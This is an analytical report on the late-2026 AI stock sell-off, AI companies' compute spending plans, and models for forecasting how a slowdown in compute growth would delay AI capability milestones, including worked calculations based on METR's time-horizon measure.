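The comparison with telecom cables is weaker on how long the equipment lasts. A buried fibre-optic cable can work for 25 years or more, and engineers can make it carry far more data by fitting better lasers and receivers at its ends. Nobody can upgrade an old chip this way. The telecom companies' surplus was still useful when streaming video became popular after 2005, but AI chips stored in 2026 would be worth little by 2032. The long-lived parts of the AI boom are the buildings, power stations and grid connections. These make new chips cheaper to install, but the chips usually make up more than half the cost of an AI data centre.

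Most telecom fibre was unused in 2001, whereas sellers of computing power in 2026 say they have almost none to spare. But companies such as Global Crossing and Qwest had made telecom demand look stronger than it was by swapping capacity with other carriers, and part of today's demand is funded by investors. Much of CoreWeave's order book depends on OpenAI, which was still raising funds in December to pay for its growth. If OpenAI had to cut its orders, some of the apparent shortage could turn out to be a surplus.

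### Training runs and models in use

Laboratories seldom announce cancelling or shrinking a training run, so much less is known about training than about share prices. No laboratory is known to have cut training by 4 December for lack of money. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra isn't an example, because the company gave safety as the reason and announced the decision eight days before the Nasdaq's record. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out during the sell-off.

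A laboratory that cuts training for safety keeps its money and chips, so it can resume once the problem is solved. A laboratory that runs out of money may lose its chips too. Outsiders could struggle to tell the two cases apart, since a company short of cash might describe a smaller training run as caution. OpenAI's revenue had only just begun to slow in September, so there is little reason to suspect that it did this with GPT-6.1 Astra.

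Anthropic and the Chinese company MiniMax also released new models during or just after the worst weeks. These releases are weak evidence about the effect of the sell-off, because the developers had paid for most of the training beforehand. If Fithian is right that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train, a decision in November to train less would not affect the models on sale until spring 2027 at the earliest.

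No widely used model is known to have gone offline because its owner ran short of money. OpenAI announced the final shutdown of GPT-4o during the sell-off, but it had begun withdrawing the model in 2025, when AI shares were rising. Users were in some ways better off during the sell-off, because OpenAI and Anthropic had cut prices on some models. The price cuts also make OpenAI's stalled revenue hard to interpret. If prices fall by 20 per cent and use rises by 25 per cent, revenue stays the same. Without usage figures from OpenAI, outsiders can't tell whether people were turning away from its models.

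### A correction or a lasting fall

One reading is that investors had become too optimistic about AI and were correcting the way they financed it. David Kelly, chief global strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, called the fall "a mild cold" on 20 November and expected it to pass in a week or two. Two weeks later, shares had partly recovered and were falling again. The credit market supports his view better than share prices do, because lenders kept financing strong companies and well-secured projects. If so, weaker companies would have to build less or sell themselves to richer ones, and total AI compute would keep growing.

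Others read the sell-off as the start of a lasting fall in investment. Four of the five biggest spenders were already spending more cash than they earned, and OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing just as the company needed growth to justify larger orders. Limits on construction could reduce investment further, even by companies with plenty of money. UA.News reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that local moratoriums could affect 45 per cent of planned data-centre capacity in the United States. A slowdown could also lead to further cuts, because a laboratory with less compute has less to sell, and lower sales make it harder to raise money for more compute.

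Bank of America expected AI-related debt issues to rise by 31 per cent to $685 billion in 2027, then drop by 23 per cent to $531 billion in 2028. That would still be slightly above the 2026 level, which these figures imply was about $523 billion.

For 2026 and most of 2027, the evidence favours a correction, because companies have ordered much of the equipment and sold much of the capacity in advance. There is far less evidence about 2028. The strongest spending figures also cover a quarter that ended before the sell-off began for most of the companies. The first good evidence of how the companies responded should come in late January and February 2027, when they report results and most of them normally give their spending plans for the year.

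## Forecasting capability when compute grows more slowly or shrinks

If companies buy less computing power from 2028 on, forecasters will need to estimate how much later AI systems will reach a given level. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a way to do this for METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated rate of success, usually 50 per cent. Between 2019 and 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute that developers used for research also grew at a steady rate. The paper links these two trends in a rule that is reasonable when compute grows more slowly. When compute shrinks, the rule gives an impossible answer because it leaves out the models that already exist.

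### Two equations

The model begins with an equation for how capable a new AI system is:

Y = F(AC)

Y is the time horizon in minutes, and C is the number of operations used in training. A is the quality of the methods, on a scale where doubling A helps as much as doubling C. The product AC is the system's effective compute, and the function F converts effective compute into a time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues assume only that F is smooth at this stage.

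Another equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, t is time in years, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the compute researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how strongly experiment compute affects that speed. If λ is 0.5, researchers need four times as much compute to double the speed. The exponent β (beta) sets how much harder improvements are to find as methods get better. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β, so if β is 0.5 and A has risen fourfold, the same compute produces half the growth rate.

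When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If methods improved any faster, the rising difficulty would outweigh the extra experiments and slow them down. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute. The two equations then combine into one rule:

growth rate of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

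Gamma (γ) is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent and methods stay the same. Since the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Because these rates are exponential, half the rate of a fourfold yearly increase is a twofold yearly increase.

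The paper puts γ at about 0.45 and takes a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. The horizon should therefore grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute. In OpenAI's history the two grew at nearly the same rate, which is close enough to the prediction to give it some support.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. The models in each family share nearly the same methods but differ greatly in training compute. If the theory is right, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

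The researchers ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR normally would, and otherwise estimated horizons from scores on other tests. After they gave each combination of model family and test its own starting level, a single slope explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation among 30 data points, which covered a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text, which was too little for the largest. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95 per cent.

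A curve that flattens towards the top fits even better, at 97 per cent. On that curve, each further gain takes more compute than the last, so a compute slowdown delays AI's ability to do one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

The test checks only F, the link between effective compute and the horizon. It doesn't check whether methods would improve more slowly with fewer experiments. The main evidence that they would is that compute and horizons rose together for several years, but the number of researchers and the amount of training data also rose in those years. Nobody has yet been able to check the rule against a lasting slowdown in compute, so its central prediction is still an extrapolation.

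### Why distant milestones slip most

Whitfill and colleagues turned the rule into dates using a forecast of OpenAI's compute spending that The Information reported in September 2025. In that forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems would then reach 50 per cent reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

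The difference arises because the delay grows with the number of doublings left when the slowdown begins. If the horizon still has to double *n* times, each doubling used to take *d* months, and growth falls to a fraction *s* of its old rate, the delay is *n* × *d* × (1/*s* − 1) months. With seven-month doublings and growth at a third of the old rate, a milestone three doublings away slips by three and a half years, and one six doublings away slips by seven years. A model's horizon at 80 per cent reliability is shorter than its horizon at 50 per cent, so it needs more doublings to reach the same milestone.

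### OpenAI's plans in 2026

OpenAI has since changed its forecasts several times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026), the company planned in early 2026 to spend nearly $440 billion on training through 2030, with $32 billion in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027. OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic's Finances Ahead of Their IPOs* gives $121 billion for research compute in 2028. Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER*, a blog post relaying press coverage, says the 2029 figure was slightly higher and that spending would fall below $100 million in 2030. "Million" must be an error for "billion", because the total leaves about $222 billion for 2029 and 2030.

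The table's split of that $222 billion into $124 billion and $98 billion is a guess that fits the descriptions. The table also assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year and that the horizon grows at the same rate as compute.

| Year | Research compute | Change in spending | Change in compute | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $65 billion | 2.0 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
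| 2028 | $121 billion | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 9 months |
| 2029 | about $124 billion | 1.0 times | 1.4 times | about 2 years |
| 2030 | about $98 billion | 0.8 times | 1.1 times | about 7 years |

Under this plan, OpenAI's compute growth would slow sharply in 2029 even without a crash. A larger budget might not change this much. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's forecast for all compute and infrastructure spending through 2030 rose by 43 per cent between February and July, although the two figures may not cover the same things. If research spending were 43 per cent higher in every year, OpenAI would reach each level of compute about four months earlier in the years of fast growth, but the growth rates in the table would stay the same.

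OpenAI may also be unable to carry out its plans. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 31 October 2026) reported that some investors had cut their commitments during the sell-off. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year, and the company now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, compared with $25 billion and $57 billion in its early 2026 plan. The two-year totals are almost the same, so OpenAI seems to be spending its money sooner than planned.

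Within about a year, OpenAI's estimate of the cash it would use up in 2028 rose from $11 billion to $47 billion and then to $85 billion. A horizon forecast based on any one of these estimates could be out of date within months.

### Faster progress in 2026

The horizon trend has changed too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by the AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and found a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest part of the trend is uncertain.

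A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. If each doubling takes four months, models would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability by about spring 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plan begins. The paper's projected date of 2033 therefore looks much too late. Any delay from the slowdown would be in reaching longer tasks or higher reliability.

The forecast depends on why the horizon began growing faster. If research compute also grew faster after 2024, the proportional rule still holds and the table needs no change. If compute growth stayed about the same, the horizon has become more responsive to compute, and the doubling times in the table should be multiplied by 4/7, which would reduce the 2029 figure from two years to about 13 months. AI systems may also have begun to speed up research themselves, in which case compute explains less of recent progress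 than the rule assumes.

### What happens to old models when compute shrinks

In the equation for methods, A can never fall, because the right-hand side is positive as long as researchers run any experiments. The model therefore assumes that nobody forgets a method. The history of Fogbank suggests that methods can be forgotten, but the assumption is sensible for a slump of a few years in which some developers keep working.

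The proportional rule breaks that assumption when compute shrinks. If research compute falls to a tenth of its previous level, the rule reduces a 16-hour horizon to about 1.6 hours, even though the 16-hour model still exists. Part of the error comes from the step in which the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. When E falls, this step implies that methods get worse, which the original equation rules out. The rule also describes only the newest model, but people would keep using the old model if the new one were worse.

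Both mistakes are easy to correct. A forecaster can use the equation for A directly, without assuming that growth has settled, and can define the frontier as the best result among all models so far:

frontier at time t = the highest F(AC) of any model trained up to time t

The capability frontier is the level reached by the best model any developer has trained so far. It is a running maximum, so it cannot fall as long as somebody keeps that model's weights. If OpenAI stopped training but Anthropic continued, further progress at the frontier would depend on Anthropic. A funding shortage that moved chips from weak companies to strong ones might hardly slow that progress.

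### How long the frontier would stand still

The following calculation is this report's own illustration, not Whitfill and colleagues'. Suppose that methods have been improving 3.5-fold a year, and that compute for both training and experiments suddenly drops to a tenth and stays there. New models will at first be worse than the best old one, but will match it once methods have improved tenfold, because the gain in methods (A) then makes up for the loss of compute (C).

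With E constant, the equation for methods becomes dA/dt = kA^(1−β), where k is a constant. Integrating gives A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βkt. If g is the growth rate of A just after the cut, then g = k/A(0)^β, and dividing through by A(0)^β gives:

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

The growth rate before the cut was ln 3.5, or about 1.25 a year. The cut reduces experiments to a tenth of their previous level, which multiplies the growth rate by 0.1^λ. For λ = 0.5, that factor is about 0.32, so g, the growth rate just after the cut, is about 0.40 a year. With β = 0.5, A(t)/A(0) reaches 10 when (1 + 0.198t)² = 10, which takes about 11 years.

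The table shows how many years pass before new models match the old frontier. In the last two columns, compute still grows 1.4-fold a year after the cut, as it would if budgets stayed at the lower level but chips kept getting cheaper.

| Effect of research compute on methods | Cut by half | Cut to a tenth | Cut by half, then growth | Cut to a tenth, then growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (methods improve as before) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
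| λ = β = 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| λ = β = 1 | 1.6 | 72 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

A cut by half would delay progress by about a year or less under most of these assumptions. For a tenfold cut, the delay depends almost entirely on how far progress in methods relies on experiments and on whether chips keep improving. The 72-year delay falls to 4.4 years if compute grows again by 40 per cent a year, or to about 7 years if a crash also damages the chip makers and compute grows only 20 per cent a year. The delay would therefore last decades only if chips stopped getting cheaper and nobody restored the funding.

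The starting rate of 3.5-fold a year is also uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues, who estimated it, give a 95 per cent interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold a year and warn that the estimate relies on only two families of models. At 2-fold a year, every waiting time in the first two columns would be about 1.8 times as long.

A company could also shorten the wait by dividing its remaining compute differently. Whitfill and colleagues assume, from an Epoch AI estimate, that training took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute and experiments took the rest. If a company with that split lost nine-tenths of its research compute and then spent half of the remainder on training, its training compute would fall only by half, while its compute for experiments would fall to an eighteenth of its earlier level. With λ = β = 0.5 and compute constant after the cut, new models would match the old frontier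 after 2.8 years instead of 11. With both exponents at 1, the wait would be 14 years instead of 72. Later progress would be slower, however, because the reduction in experiments would slow the improvement of methods even further.

### Training the old model further

The illustration assumes that developers train every new model from scratch. But they can also train an old one further, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, and a company with little compute would have even more reason to do so.

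Some forecasters treat AI development as one long training run. In their model, each new operation adds to the effective compute accumulated so far, and it adds more if methods have improved. After a tenfold cut in compute, the growth of effective compute falls to a tenth of its former rate, then partly recovers until it matches the growth rate of methods, so progress slows but does not stop. Their middle estimate is that progress would be about six times slower than if compute had stayed constant, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8.

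In a simple version of this model, the slowdown factor after a tenfold cut is 10^((λ+β)/(1+β)), which is 4.6 when λ and β are both 0.5 and 10 when both are 1. The forecasters' estimate of six lies between these values, so their disagreement with the table above is mostly about whether developers can build on old weights and much less about the exponents.

Both pictures simplify what developers do. More training can improve a finished model for a while, but a new design usually means starting again. The single-run model leaves out the compute this takes, so a real tenfold cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than it implies. But no sensible company would spend 11 years training models from scratch that were worse than one it already had. The frontier would most likely advance slowly through further training, with an occasional larger step when a developer could afford a new model.

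The sixfold slowdown is relative to constant compute, but compute has recently been growing. If training compute and better methods have each been multiplying effective compute by about 3.5 a year, holding training compute constant would halve the growth rate of effective compute. A further sixfold slowdown would make growth about twelve times slower than the recent trend.

### Human and AI researchers

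In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, only experiments improve methods, and the number of researchers makes no difference. In an appendix, they let methods depend on both experimental compute and human work, with about two-thirds of the weight on human work. Halving compute growth while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year would then reduce horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

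Keeping staff matters much more after a deep cut. If every researcher stays on in the tenfold illustration, the same mixture shortens the wait from 11 years to 5 with λ = β = 0.5, and from 72 years to 15 with both exponents at 1. Whether staff would stay depends on the cause of the cut. A company that lost its chips to an export rule might keep its staff, but one that ran out of money would dismiss people too, and its wait would be closer to the one in the original table.

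AI systems that do research could change the forecast more. The main model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without additional compute. If better methods produce AI systems that are better at research, those systems can speed up further improvements, and progress can accelerate as long as this effect outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. After a cut, however, these systems would compete for chips with the experiments they design.

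It is uncertain how far reasoning can replace experiments. Forecasters who expect AI research to remain limited by experiments think extra AI researchers would add little after a large cut, because those researchers would be waiting for results. If researchers can instead learn enough from small experiments, it becomes more plausible that methods would improve as before, as in the top row of the table. Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until such a singularity begins.

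### When a slowdown would show

A fall in investment takes time to affect AI models. A reader argued to Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that a burst bubble would hurt AI more than the dot-com crash hurt the internet, because growing investment drives both compute and the number of people in the field. Todd agreed that a lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI considerably. But he pointed out that shares can crash without such a fall, and that past investment has already paid for some future growth. If companies cut spending now, the effect might not appear for a couple of years, and by then further advances might have brought investors back.

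The reader found this persuasive and became less worried that lower investment and slower progress would reinforce each other. Todd noted, however, that his argument had first relied on the largest technology companies having steady income from other business, and that by the time of the exchange more of the compute investment came from debt. The rise in CoreWeave's borrowing costs in autumn 2026 suggests he was right to add this qualification.

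Progress in methods would also respond slowly. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay about compute growth, guessed with low confidence that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, this progress would take two or three years to slow to half its former rate. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, the growth rate of A halves after 1/(βg) years when E is constant. If A starts out growing 3.5-fold a year, halving in two to three years implies a β of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. With λ = β = 1/3, the wait after a tenfold cut with constant compute is about six years, so the commenter's guess supports neither the shortest nor the longest figures in the table.

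This lag also shows a weakness in the proportional rule. Whitfill and colleagues say that the growth rate of methods approaches its new value with a half-life of months, which is roughly true when compute is growing quickly. The half-life is ln 2 divided by λ times the growth rate of E. With λ = 0.5, it is about 13 months if compute grows 3.55-fold a year and about four years if compute grows only 1.4-fold. The rule therefore predicts a sharp slowdown too early. The same commenter expected progress to become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032 if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029.

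Restarting would also take time. In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. Longer waits slow growth even when money is available, because investors prefer to see some returns before paying for the next step. If OpenAI's computing capacity kept growing at its 2025 rate, it would be worth a trillion dollars in 2030. Edelman and Ho estimated that longer waits would delay this to around 2035.

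Edelman and Ho admit that a determined builder can be much faster. xAI completed the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. They also note that a laboratory can keep scaling up its training runs for a year or two by taking chips from other work, which would hide a slowdown in total compute. After a bust, however, the waiting times would apply again. If investors cancelled a chip factory in 2027 and changed their minds in 2029, its first chips might arrive in 2033 or 2034.

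### How steep the drop would be

Forecasters also disagree about how suddenly money could run out. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the compute of the largest training systems grew 3.55-fold a year between GPT-4's system of 2022 and one due in 2026, while the cost of a system grew 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the essay describes as barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it describes as out of reach unless AI has transformed the economy by then. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the increase of about 2,000-fold projected for 2022 to 2028 would then take 22 years.

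A commenter thought this too pessimistic, because chip makers would have to accept smaller profits in a slump and AI used only a small part of the most advanced chip production. Compute might therefore grow 1.56-fold a year. The reply was that even removing the whole profit margin would shorten the 22 years by less than three, because it can be removed only once. That is right about a single price cut, but the commenter's faster growth also relies on factories producing more chips, which could continue for longer.

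In 2025 some critics of fast AI forecasts described the same problem as a cliff. They argued that research budgets could not keep growing much longer, so a forecast depended heavily on how much compute a milestone needed. An AI system as good as the best human programmers might arrive on time if it needed 2027 levels of compute, but might not arrive until the mid-2030s or later if it needed 2028 levels. One critic noted that OpenAI's expected research budget for 2028 was larger than all the venture capital that enterprise software companies had raised in 2024, and doubted that OpenAI could ever again raise as much as it was then raising.

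That doubt was wrong. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), and Anthropic's IPO raised most of another $100 billion in November. But CNA also reports that OpenAI was on track to spend the March money by 2028, so the money could still run out, though later than the critics expected.

Other forecasters expected a milder slowdown. They argued that a company close to such a milestone would have fast-growing revenue, which would attract more investment even if growth slowed somewhat. A laboratory that cut its research would also lose little ground if its rivals had to make the same cut. OpenAI's early 2026 plan gives this view some support. OpenAI expected to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and to lose $25 billion in cash, so without any training it would have had about $7 billion left over.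 It now expects to lose $45 billion, which is more than that training budget, so stopping all training would no longer cover the loss unless it has also spent much more on training than planned.

Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both claimed that each model earns back its own research costs and that companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next one. Epoch AI examines this claim in *Can AI companies become profitable* and cautions against accepting it on the two chief executives' word. If the claim is true, a funding shortage would mainly delay new models, and the companies could survive on their existing ones.

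Cheap chip time after a crash would reduce the drop for anyone who still had money to train models. But chip owners earning so little would not buy replacements, and chip makers without customers would stop improving their products. The cheap compute would help for a few years, and then conditions would be closer to the table's constant-compute columns.

### What to change in a forecast

A forecaster who thinks a funding collapse is likely should predict later dates for new capabilities, but should not lower the estimate of what the best existing model can do on a fixed set of tasks. None of the mechanisms in these forecasting models reduces that capability. What most people are able to use could still decline, because prices can rise and companies can withdraw models.

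*If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* gives a chance of at least 80 per cent that AI investment will fall sharply within five years and stay down for three months or more. But a three-month fall would barely change the amount of compute in use, so a forecaster who accepts that figure still needs a separate estimate for a fall that lasts several years.

The change should also depend on how far away the milestone is. Suppose companies have already paid for two more years of growth at the recent rate, and that compute then grows 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. Under the proportional rule, progress then slows to about 27 per cent of its former speed. A milestone that was two years away on the old trend would still arrive on time, while one that was four years away would take nine and a half years. The true delay would probably be shorter because progress in methods slows gradually,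 but the forecast for the near milestone would still be much more reliable than the forecast for the distant one.

If the forecaster thinks such a slowdown has a 30 per cent chance, the median date for the distant milestone is still four years away, because there is a 70 per cent chance that growth continues. The average waiting time, however, rises to about 5.7 years. The median alone does not reflect that risk, so a forecast should also give the date by which the milestone is 90 per cent likely to have arrived.
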